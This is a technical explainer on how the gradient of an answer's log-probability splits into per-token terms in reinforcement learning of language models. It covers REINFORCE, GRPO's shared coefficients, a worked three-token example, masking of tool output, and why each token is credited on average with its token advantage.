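# How the log-probability gradient of a whole answer splits into per-token terms, and what that means for credit assignment in reinforcement learning of language models

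## Language models as policies, and the question of which tokens earned the reward

In reinforcement learning of language models, developers have a model answer a set of questions, grade each answer, and adjust the model so that well-graded answers become more probable. The grade is usually a single number for the whole answer, which may be thousands of words long. But the model produces the answer one small piece of text, or token, at a time, and it could have chosen a different token at each step. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of those choices affected the grade.

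Common training methods take the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability, which is a sum with one term per token, and multiply it by a number computed from the reward. This calculation looks simple, but its effect on individual tokens is less obvious.

### Tokens, prefixes and policies

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are a single token, while a twelve-word German title in the same textbook breaks into 27 tokens.

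The model predicts each token from the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. In the textbook's example, the prefix is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other tokens smaller probabilities. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again. If the program draws "all", the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.77 for the next draw.

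The probability of writing "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for an answer of any length. If the prompt is $x$ and the answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

This factorization is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent, because each factor is the probability of a token given everything written before it.

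For each token in its vocabulary, the network first computes a logit, a raw number that can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, a step that students carry out by hand in Calvin University's course notebook *Logits in Causal Language Models*. Softmax raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Increasing one token's logit makes that token more probable and all the others less so. When there are only two candidates, their probabilities depend only on $s$, the first candidate's logit minus the second's. The first candidate's probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is 0.5 at $s = 0$ and about 0.9 at $s = 2.2$.

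The logits depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them. Training changes the parameters, which changes the logits and therefore the probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model fits this definition. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) treats the prefix as the situation and the next token as the action, with the reward arriving only after the last token. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations instead treat the entire answer as a single action. Both descriptions are legitimate, but the question of which tokens earned the reward arises only in the first, because the second doesn't divide the answer into smaller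 actions.

### One number for a whole answer

A sequence-level reward is one number for a complete answer. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with a reward close to this. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward had two equally weighted parts, neither of which judged the reasoning itself. One checked the result by comparing a final mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against test cases. The other checked the format, mainly whether the model had put its reasoning between the prescribed tags.

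The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, the average over all the answers the model might write, weighted by how probable each one is:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x, y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The parameters appear only in the probabilities. Feng's blog post on credit assignment, *Training LLMs using RL*, stresses that the reward comes from outside the model and that we cannot differentiate it with respect to the parameters. Adjusting the network can make the model write a given wrong answer less often, but it cannot make that answer right.

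Developers raise $J$ by gradient ascent. The gradient of $J$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the expected reward changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small distance along the gradient raises the expected reward, and repeating this step raises it much further, at least until it reaches a local maximum. The learning rate sets the size of each step.

The sum over $y$ has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible answers of just ten tokens, so the gradient has to be estimated from a sample.

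### A training step in words

The basic method for doing this is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) presented for small networks of randomly firing units in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In the version relevant here, the network acts for a number of time steps and receives a single reward at the end. Each parameter then changes by the product of the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and a sum with one term per time step. The baseline is a number chosen to reduce noise in the update without changing its average. Williams proved that, with the same learning rate for every parameter, the average update points in the direction of the gradient of the expected reward.

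For a language model, each term in the sum over time steps is what may be termed a token score: the gradient of the logarithm of the sampled token's probability. Despite the name it is not a grade. It is a direction in the space of parameters, the one that most quickly makes this token more probable after this prefix. (The logarithm is there because it turns the product of probabilities into a sum.)

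*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which gets its baseline from a group of answers to the same question. In a simplified training step, the model writes several answers to a question, which differ because it draws each token at random. A grader gives each answer one number. The program subtracts the group's average from each number, so better answers end up positive and worse ones negative, and then divides by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's coefficient. It multiplies the token score of every token in an answer by that answer's coefficient. It then adds up the products over all the tokens, answers and questions in the batch, and moves the parameters a little in the resulting direction. The full method also limits how much a reused sample can count and penalizes drift from a frozen reference model.

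This report uses "shared coefficient" to mean giving every token of an answer the same coefficient. *DeepSeekMath* calls this coefficient the "advantage", as do most later papers. In reinforcement learning, that word has an older and stricter meaning, which concerns the worth of a particular action in a particular situation. A number computed from the whole answer may not measure that.

Each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. An answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later in training. For an answer of the maximum length, a single coefficient multiplied all 65,536 token scores. If all 16 answers to a question earned the same reward, every coefficient for that question was zero, so those rewards contributed nothing to the update.

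Feng describes the same procedure with a schoolchild in place of the model. The child solves math problems, and a machine checks only what she writes in the answer blank. If the answer is right, someone nudges every neuron in her brain to make everything she just wrote more likely, including her scratch work. If it is wrong, the nudges make all of it less likely. The analogy is a fair picture of how blunt the method is, but it leaves out the comparison with other attempts at the same problem.

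### An answer of three tokens

A policy small enough to work out by hand makes all this easier to follow. It writes answers of exactly three tokens.

The first token is a greeting, "So" or "Well", with probability 0.5 each, and has no effect on what follows. The second token commits the answer to plan A or plan B, with probability 0.5 each. The third token is the final answer, which is right with probability 0.9 after plan A and 0.3 after plan B. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

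Each choice is between two tokens, so it needs only one logit. The answer has two logits because the choice after A is different from the choice after B.

| Choice | Logit | Starting value | Probability it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | $u$ | 0 | "So": 0.5 |
| Plan | $v$ | 0 | plan A: 0.5 |
| Answer after plan A | $w_A$ | 2.20 | right: 0.9 |
| Answer after plan B | $w_B$ | −0.85 | right: 0.3 |

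These four numbers are the policy's only parameters. In a real network, the same parameters are used to compute every token's probability, so the choices would not be separate. Keeping them separate here lets us see what happens to each choice by itself.

The policy can write eight different answers. The most probable are "So", plan A, right and "Well", plan A, right, each with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. With so few answers the expected reward needs no sampling:

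$$J = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6.$$

The first 0.5 is the probability of plan A, which depends on $v$, and the second is the probability of plan B. The 0.9 depends on $w_A$ and the 0.3 on $w_B$. None of these numbers depends on the greeting's logit $u$.

Now suppose a training step samples four answers:

- "So", plan A, right: reward 1
- "Well", plan A, right: reward 1
- "So", plan B, right: reward 1
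- "Well", plan B, wrong: reward 0

The group's average is 0.75, so the first three answers get a coefficient of +0.25 and the last gets −0.75. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would change these to about +0.58 and −1.73 but keep their signs.) The update multiplies the score of every token in the last answer by −0.75, including the word "Well", the plan that made a wrong answer likely, and the wrong answer itself. In the second answer, it multiplies the score of the same word "Well" by +0.25. "So" happens to appear only in correct answers, and plan B appears once with a positive coefficient and once with a negative one.

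### Which token earned it?

The general problem is much older than language models. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Minsky, who observed in 1961 that a single success follows from a vast number of internal decisions and asked how to distribute the credit among them. The survey describes the problem as using limited experience to learn how much an action influences an outcome. With few samples, it is hard to tell a good decision from good luck. In one example, a small decision problem offers two possible actions at every stage, but the first action alone determines whether the reward comes. Someone who sees only the actions and the final reward cannot tell from one run that the first action determined the result.

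The same survey distinguishes this problem from deciding which parameters inside a network deserve credit. The two problems are easy to separate in the three-token policy, where each choice has its own logit, but hard to separate in a language model.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) notes that a language model generates token by token but typically receives one reward for the final response. *DTCA* (2026) similarly objects that such rewards give little information about individual tokens. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several passes, so the difficulty does not depend on writing from left to right.

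Credit assignment gets harder as answers get longer. By Zhang's figures, answers to easy mathematics problems take about 500 tokens and hard competition problems can take more than 30,000. Totals are higher still when a model works as an agent, using tools over many turns. In one set-up for repairing software, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. One bad tool call at the third turn can make such a run fail, and a shared coefficient then penalises that call and dozens of sensible later actions equally. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose new ways of assigning credit. Some of these methods give tokens different coefficients by using a critic, a second model trained to predict the expected reward from a prefix.

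Williams had already noticed that the version of REINFORCE with one reward at the end was especially slow in simulations, and found this unsurprising because the method works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that a reward only at the end may not be enough for complex mathematics, and also tries rewarding each reasoning step.

Reinforcement learning can still work with one coefficient per answer and no judgement of intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It would be hard to explain how the model learned which parts of its reasoning to keep if the shared coefficient gave every token, even those in a greeting, equal credit. The gradient is a sum over tokens but the reward is a single number, so the question is what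 credit each token receives.

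## The logarithmic derivative of a product, and the sum over tokens

The sum over tokens comes from the product rule of calculus, which involves neither rewards nor language. The reward enters through a different identity that also involves a logarithm. Keeping these two rules separate makes it easier to see why every token has the same coefficient and when the sum over tokens is unavailable.

### From a product to a sum

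If $f$ and $g$ are functions of the same variable, the product rule gives the derivative of their product:

$$(fg)' = f'g + fg'.$$

Dividing both sides by $fg$ gives

$$\frac{(fg)'}{fg} = \frac{f'}{f} + \frac{g'}{g}.$$

The ratio $f'/f$ is called the logarithmic derivative of $f$ because it equals the derivative of $\log f$. It measures relative change. If a small step raises $f$ by 1% and $g$ by 2%, it raises their product by about 3%.

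To include a third factor $h$, we can treat $fg$ as a single function and apply the rule again, which adds $h'/h$ to the right-hand side. Continuing in this way for $T$ factors gives

$$\frac{(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_T)'}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_T} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{f_t'}{f_t}.$$

The factors must be differentiable, and they must be positive for their logarithms to exist. Token probabilities meet both conditions because softmax gives every token a probability above zero that varies smoothly with the logits. Williams points out in his proof that even an outcome of probability zero would not cause a problem, because it would never occur and we would never need its score.

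The probability of an answer is a product with one factor per token, so the rule applies directly:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term on the right is a token score.

The ordinary product rule would also give one term per token, but each term would contain the probabilities of all the other tokens. The logarithmic derivative divides by the whole product, which cancels them. Taking the logarithm also keeps the numbers manageable. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $10^{-301}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, but its logarithm is about −693.

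A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can evaluate a finished answer much faster. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that one pass of the network over the answer yields the probabilities of all its tokens. Training code typically multiplies each log-probability by its coefficient, sums the results and differentiates the total. It doesn't need to compute the token scores separately, so developers don't normally see them.

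Williams derived his sum over time steps differently, by imagining a separate copy of the network for each step, with the same weights in every copy. Changing a shared weight changes every copy, so its effect on the expected reward is the sum of its effects through each copy. He used the logarithm of a product elsewhere in the paper, for networks with several output units that fire independently.

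### Token scores in the three-token answer

In the three-token policy, the first candidate for each choice has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the logit for that choice. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $s$ is $1-p$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$, for the second candidate, is $-p$. Williams derived the same formula for units that output 1 or 0, where the score is the output minus $p$, multiplied by the unit's input.

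| Token | Probability | Logit | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.5 | $u$ | +0.5 |
| "Well" | 0.5 | $u$ | −0.5 |
| Plan A | 0.5 | $v$ | +0.5 |
| Plan B | 0.5 | $v$ | −0.5 |
| Right, after plan A | 0.9 | $w_A$ | +0.1 |
| Wrong, after plan A | 0.1 | $w_A$ | −0.9 |
| Right, after plan B | 0.3 | $w_B$ | +0.7 |
| Wrong, after plan B | 0.7 | $w_B$ | −0.3 |

The score of "Well" is negative (−0.5) because lowering $u$ makes "Well" more probable. A negative score does not mean the token was bad.

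For the answer "So", plan A, right, the scores are 0.5 for $u$, 0.5 for $v$ and 0.1 for $w_A$. The probability of this answer doesn't depend on $w_B$, so the score for $w_B$ is zero. We can check the sum by raising all four logits by 0.01. The probability of the answer rises from 0.225 to about 0.2275, an increase of about 1.1%, which matches 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1).

In the sampled group of four, this answer had a coefficient of +0.25, so it contributes 0.125 to the update of $u$, 0.125 to that of $v$ and only 0.025 to that of $w_A$. The contribution for the greeting, which has no effect on the reward, is five times as large as the one for the correct final answer.

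This difference comes from the probabilities, because all three tokens share one reward coefficient. After plan A, the model already gave the right answer a probability of 90%, which left little room for it to rise, while the greeting had a probability of only 50%. But another correct answer may begin with "Well" and push $u$ the other way, so we can't tell from one answer what the greeting gains on average.

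### Two uses of the logarithm

Derivations of policy-gradient methods often combine two steps because both involve the gradient of a log-probability. One step turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over samples. The other splits the gradient of an answer's log-probability into a sum over tokens.

The averaging step uses the log-derivative identity. The derivative of $\log p$ is $p'/p$, so multiplying by $p$ gives

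$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p.$$

In the expected reward $J$, only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The middle expression is a plain sum over every possible answer. The last one weights each answer by its probability, so it is an average that we can estimate by sampling answers and averaging $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The logarithm's derivative divides by the answer's probability, which compensates for common answers being sampled more often. Williams uses this identity in the proof that the average REINFORCE update follows the gradient.

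The identity also holds when the policy makes a single choice and there is no product. Suppose that choice is right with probability $p = 0.9$, as it is after plan A. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $p(1-p) = 0.09$. When we sample, nine samples in ten have a reward of 1 and a score of 0.1, and the rest have a reward of 0, so the average of reward times score is also 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

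The product rule applies even without a reward. When developers first train a language model to predict existing text, they raise the log-probability of that text without using a grader or sampling from the model. The gradient is again a sum of token scores, with a coefficient of 1 for every token.

REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the score of the whole answer, which is the gradient of its log-probability. Because the answer's probability is a product of token probabilities, this score is a sum of per-token terms. By the distributive law, the reward multiplies every term, so all tokens share the same coefficient even if they did not contribute equally to the reward.

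### One action or many

The same algebra shows that we can treat either the whole answer or each token as an action. Both versions have the same expected reward, as Han and Hu note.

If each token is an action, REINFORCE multiplies each token's score by the total reward that arrives from that token onward. The only reward comes at the end, so this total is $R$ for every token, and

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

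The right-hand side is the update for a single action. The two sides are equal for every sampled answer, not just on average. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt changes both sides equally.

So calling each token an action, rather than the whole answer, does not by itself change credit assignment. *Back to Basics* (2024) goes further and argues that modelling partial answers is unnecessary when training on human preferences. Part of its argument is that appending a token has a completely predictable result, so the whole process reduces to one choice with one payoff. This reduction is right for REINFORCE with a reward at the end, but evaluating partial answers may still be useful, because a critic that does so can give tokens different coefficients. Experiments are needed to determine whether those coefficients are better.

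The two versions also give different updates when some of the reward arrives early. Suppose a grader gave the three-token policy 0.2 for opening with "So", and then 1 for a right answer. The single-action update would multiply all three token scores by 1.2. The token-by-token update would multiply the first token's score by 1.2 and the other two by 1, because the plan and the final answer came too late to affect the 0.2. Williams noted in 1992 that rewards of this kind could allow better credit assignment, but did not work out the details.

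The penalty for drifting from the reference model is a common example of early reward, and developers can calculate it token by token. According to Lambert, many implementations subtract it from the reward before computing coefficients, while many GRPO implementations keep it as a separate term. Developers who reuse samples from an older model must also choose between importance ratios for whole answers and for single tokens.

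### Text the model did not write

Many models now search the web, query databases or run code while answering. The full record of such a run mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens that came from a tool. If $M$ is the set of positions that the model wrote, the probability of the record $y$ is

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t \in M} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) \prod_{t \notin M} P_{\text{tool}}(y_t \mid \text{prefix}).$$

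The tool's probabilities do not contain the model's parameters, so their logarithms have zero gradient and drop out of the sum. We therefore don't need to know these probabilities, and the method works even with a search engine we can't differentiate. The model's parameters affect which documents come back only through the query, and the scores of the query's tokens already account for that effect.

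Training code has to apply this rule explicitly, because the network computes a probability for every token in the record, including the retrieved ones. The probabilities of retrieved tokens depend on the parameters but are not factors in the probability of the run. Developers therefore multiply the per-token losses by a mask, a list with 1 for each token the model wrote and 0 for the others. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, the returned rows stay in the prefix so that the model can read them, but they contribute nothing to the gradient. Without the mask, successful runs would also train the model to reproduce the contents of the database. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that unexpected text from the environment causes large spikes in the gradient when the mask is missing.

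*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of the mask on a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Averaged over seven datasets, the model's answers matched the reference exactly 43.1% of the time with the mask and 34.3% without it, and the mask helped on all seven. The gain was much smaller in *ZeroSearch* (2025), which used a simulated search engine and a 3-billion-parameter model. The average score was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it, and the mask made no difference on two of the seven datasets.

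*SSRL* (2025) found that masking the retrieved information also improves performance when the model plays the part of the search engine and writes that information itself. The policy generates those tokens, so their scores belong in the sum and masking them removes real terms. Masking must therefore help in some way other than correcting the gradient, perhaps by reducing noise, and the same effect may explain part of the gain with real search engines.

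The sum also has to use the exact tokens that the model sampled. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes an easy mistake, in which a program turns the model's tokens into text to look for a tool call, then turns the text back into tokens for training. The model may have written "hello" as "he" and "llo", but the conversion back produces the single token "hello". The same text then has different factors, so the update applies to a token sequence that the model never sampled. Storing the original tokens, instead of recovering them from the text, avoids this.

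Agents that edit their own history, for example by replacing dozens of earlier turns with a short summary when the context window fills up, pose a harder problem. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last edit as part of the prompt and masking it, which can leave only a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. It also claims that the objective is otherwise undefined, which seems too strong. The product rule requires the probability of each token given the text the model had in front of it when it generated that token. A program could store those texts and score each stretch separately, although this would take more memory and computation than a single pass.

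### Where the sum over tokens fails

The product rule doesn't help with a probability that is a sum. For example, the probability that the three-token policy gives a right answer, by either plan, is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6.

The logarithm of this sum does not split into a term for the plan and a term for the answer. To find its gradient, we can apply the log-derivative identity to each path $z$ that ends in a right answer. If $p$ is the total probability of these paths, then

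$$\nabla \log p = \sum_z \frac{p(z)}{p}\,\nabla \log p(z).$$

The weight $p(z)/p$ is the posterior probability of the path, meaning how likely it is that the model took this path given that the answer was right. Plan A accounts for 0.45 of the 0.6, so its posterior probability is 0.75, and that of plan B is 0.25. For the plan's logit $v$, the gradient is

$$0.75 \times 0.5 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

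As a check, raising $v$ by 0.01 raises the probability of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.6015, a relative increase of 0.25%. Each path's score still splits over its tokens, but the total is an average over paths with different tokens, so it has no single list of tokens to split over.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this formula. A model can reach a correct answer through many chains of reasoning, and the paper proves that the gradient of the log-probability of success equals the average score of the chains that succeed. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the method differs from REINFORCE only in dividing the summed scores by the number of successes instead of the number of samples. *RL2ML* (2026) starts from the same result about the gradient.

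In the group of four sampled answers, the three correct ones have plan scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0.5. REINFORCE divides this sum by four and gets 0.125, an estimate of the gradient of the success probability, whose true value is 0.15. Dividing by three instead gives 0.167, an estimate of the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, whose true value is 0.25. This second estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of samples grows. Using the logarithm gives much more weight to hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the logarithm multiplies that question's gradient by 100.

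Diffusion language models have the same difficulty with a single, fully specified answer, because they can fill in its tokens in different orders. Suppose a model fills in "New York" one token at a time, choosing the order at random. The probability of the text is half the probability of writing "New" and then "York", plus half the probability of writing "York" and then "New". For ten tokens there are 3,628,800 orders. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting log-probability as intractable.

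One solution is to approximate it with a lower bound, as *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) does. Hiding random parts of the finished answer and measuring how well the model predicts them gives an estimate of the bound. The bound is a sum with one term per token, but the terms are not log-probabilities of tokens given a prefix. Some earlier methods had used them that way in GRPO. When Ou and colleagues did this on Sudoku puzzles, training became unstable and eventually collapsed. Training was fast and stable when they kept the bound whole and treated the answer as one action.

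Their full method scored 86.0 on Sudoku, while two earlier methods with the same starting model scored 22.2 and 23.1. The gap was far smaller on grade-school mathematics, where the scores were 82.0, 78.0 and 80.1. The choice between one action and many can't fully explain these gains, because the pieces add up to the bound, so both versions would give the same update with fresh samples and a shared coefficient. They differ in the importance ratios for reused samples, which raise $e$ to the power of either the separate pieces or their average.

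Another solution is to record the order in which the model filled in the answer. The probability of that trajectory is again a product, with one factor per pass. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* notes that the trajectory's log-probability gives an exact policy-gradient estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) also treats each pass as an action. The gradient then splits into one term per pass, and each pass can fill in several tokens.

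## What each token is credited with on average

Tokens that share a coefficient can still get different credit on average. Averaged over all the answers the model might write, each token's term is the same as if its coefficient had been the token advantage, even though nobody calculates the token advantage. This quantity is how much choosing that token raises or lowers the expected reward, compared with the policy's average choice at that prefix.

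### Why a token score averages to zero

Take any prefix $h$. The probabilities of all the possible next tokens add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. Changing the parameters can move probability from one token to another but can't change the total, so the gradients of these probabilities add up to zero. By the log-derivative identity,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

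The left-hand side is the average token score at this prefix. For example, after plan A in the three-token policy, the right answer has probability 0.9 and score +0.1, while the wrong one has probability 0.1 and score −0.9. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The average stays at zero if we multiply the score by a number that doesn't depend on which token the model draws. That number can depend on the prompt and every earlier token, because they are fixed before the model draws this token.

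### Replacing the reward with the token advantage

Let $V(h)$ be the expected reward from prefix $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ the expected reward once the model has added token $a$ to it. Both assume that the model writes the rest of the answer with its current probabilities. The token advantage is the difference,

$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h).$$

REINFORCE's term for position $t$ is the reward $R$ times the score of the token $y_t$ given the prefix $h_t$. We can average this term in stages.

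1. Hold the prefix and the token fixed, and average over everything the model might write afterwards. The score depends only on the prefix and the token, so it stays the same. Only the reward varies, and its average is $Q(h_t,y_t)$.
2. Hold only the prefix fixed, and average over the token. We can subtract $V(h_t)$ from $Q(h_t,y_t)$ here, because $V(h_t)$ depends only on the prefix, and its product with the score averages to zero. What remains is the token advantage times the score.
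3. Average over the prefixes that the model might reach.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(h_t,y_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

The proof needs fresh samples from the model that is being updated. It doesn't need a grader that looks at individual tokens.

Adding up the terms gives a version of the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for decision processes in general. In the notation used here, with $d(h)$ for the probability of reaching prefix $h$, it reads

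$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_h d(h) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,Q(h,a).$$

The formula has no term with the gradient of $d(h)$, even though making plan A more probable also makes every prefix that contains plan A more common. This is because $Q(h, \text{plan A})$ already includes what happens at those later prefixes. Sutton and colleagues also showed that adding any function of the situation to $Q$ leaves the gradient unchanged, so subtracting $V$ doesn't change it either.

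Han and Hu's practical reason for using the reward in place of the advantage is that estimating the advantage would require learning a value function over prefixes. For models that reason in several parallel threads, *ThreadWeaver* (2025) similarly gives every token in every thread the same coefficient, and argues that this is the policy-gradient estimator itself and not a heuristic.

In GRPO, an answer's coefficient depends on the other answers in its group. The group's average reward also includes the answer's own reward, so it depends on the tokens that the model drew for that answer. Han and Hu show that including the answer's own reward only multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. For a group of four, this factor is 0.75.

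Dividing by the standard deviation is also harmless in this respect when the reward is 1 or 0, as follows from a proof by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, a paper on training robots. Suppose that two of the other three answers in a group of four are right. This answer's coefficient is then +0.58 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average term for each token is its advantage times its score, multiplied by the gap between the two coefficients, 1.58. This gap is always positive and is the same for every token in the answer. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore give one question more weight than another, but it doesn't move credit between the tokens of an answer. (Averaging over length and reusing old samples need separate treatment.)

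### The averages in the three-token answer

The three-token policy is small enough to check all this by hand. The table shows the average for each logit, computed both ways without a baseline.

| Logit | Average of reward × score | Average of token advantage × score |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting, $u$ | 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0 | 0, because both advantages are 0 |
| Plan, $v$ | 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.15 |
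| Answer after plan A, $w_A$ | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.045 |
| Answer after plan B, $w_B$ | 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 | 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.35 × (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.105 |

The greeting gets zero credit on average. 30% of all answers start with "So" and are right, and another 30% start with "Well" and are right. The two words have equal and opposite scores, so their contributions cancel. The plan gets an average credit of 0.15. The expected reward is 0.6 before the model chooses a plan, 0.9 after plan A and 0.3 after plan B, so the plans' advantages are +0.3 and −0.3.

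The update from a small sample can be very different from the average. In the group of four answers from the first section, the update pushed the greeting's logit by 0.125 towards "So" and the plan's logit by 0.125 towards plan A. The true averages for groups of four are 0 for the greeting and 0.1125 towards plan A for the plan.

Plan B shows that a token can become less likely on average even though every correct answer that contains it raises its probability. Without a baseline, wrong answers have a coefficient of 0, so they don't change plan B's probability. The 15% of answers that use plan B and are right raise it. But the 45% that use plan A and are right raise plan A's probability, which lowers plan B's. With a learning rate of 1, a step along the average update lowers the probability of plan B from 0.5 to about 0.46.

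A baseline of 0.6 makes the loss easier to see. Plan B then has a coefficient of +0.4 when the answer is right, which happens 30% of the time, and −0.6 when it is wrong. The coefficient averages −0.3, which is Plan B's token advantage.

The average coefficient doesn't always equal the token advantage. After plan B, the right answer has a coefficient of +0.4 and the wrong one −0.6, but their advantages are +0.7 and −0.3. Both coefficients are too low by 0.3 because the baseline is still 0.6, although the expected reward has dropped to 0.3. This error is the same whichever token the model draws, so its product with the token's score averages to zero.

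### Credit as a change in the chance of success

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward at a prefix is simply the probability of success from there. Zhao and colleagues use this to write the gradient in a form that is easier to picture. Let $P_t$ be the probability of success after the first $t$ tokens, so that $P_0$ is the probability before the model has written anything and $P_T$ is the final reward. Then

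$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[(P_t - P_{t-1})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

This form weights each token's score by the change in success probability after that token. In an answer made up of "Well", plan B and a right result, the probability starts at 0.6, stays there after "Well", falls to 0.3 after plan B and rises to 1 after the right result. The changes are 0, −0.3 and +0.7, so plan B gets negative credit even though the answer succeeded.

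When a model writes without tools, each change equals the token's advantage. When it uses a tool or controls a robot, the change also includes luck, such as whether a search returns a useful page, and the advantage is the average change over all possible outcomes in the environment.

The success probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next token equals its present value. If we expected the next token to raise it, the present value would already include that rise. This property also explains what happens to the credit a token receives for the effects of other tokens.

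*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats an answer's coefficient as a sum of unobserved contributions, one from each token. Each token's update then contains its own contribution times its score, plus the other tokens' contributions times the same score. The paper calls the second part "aliased credit (noise)" and argues that it can be much larger than the first in long answers.

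If each token's contribution is the change it makes in the success probability, the aliased credit averages to zero. The changes from earlier tokens are already fixed when the model draws this token, so multiplying them by its score gives an average of zero. The changes from later tokens average to zero whatever this token was, because the success probability is a martingale. The aliased credit is therefore noise that adds variance to the update without biasing it.

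Zhao and colleagues also prove that the squared changes add up, on average, to $P_0(1-P_0)$. This sum is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the three-token policy and can't exceed 0.25 for any policy. So an answer contains, on average, at most 25 tokens that each change the probability of success by 0.1 or more, even if it is 30,000 tokens long. Nearly all the tokens in a very long answer must have advantages close to zero.

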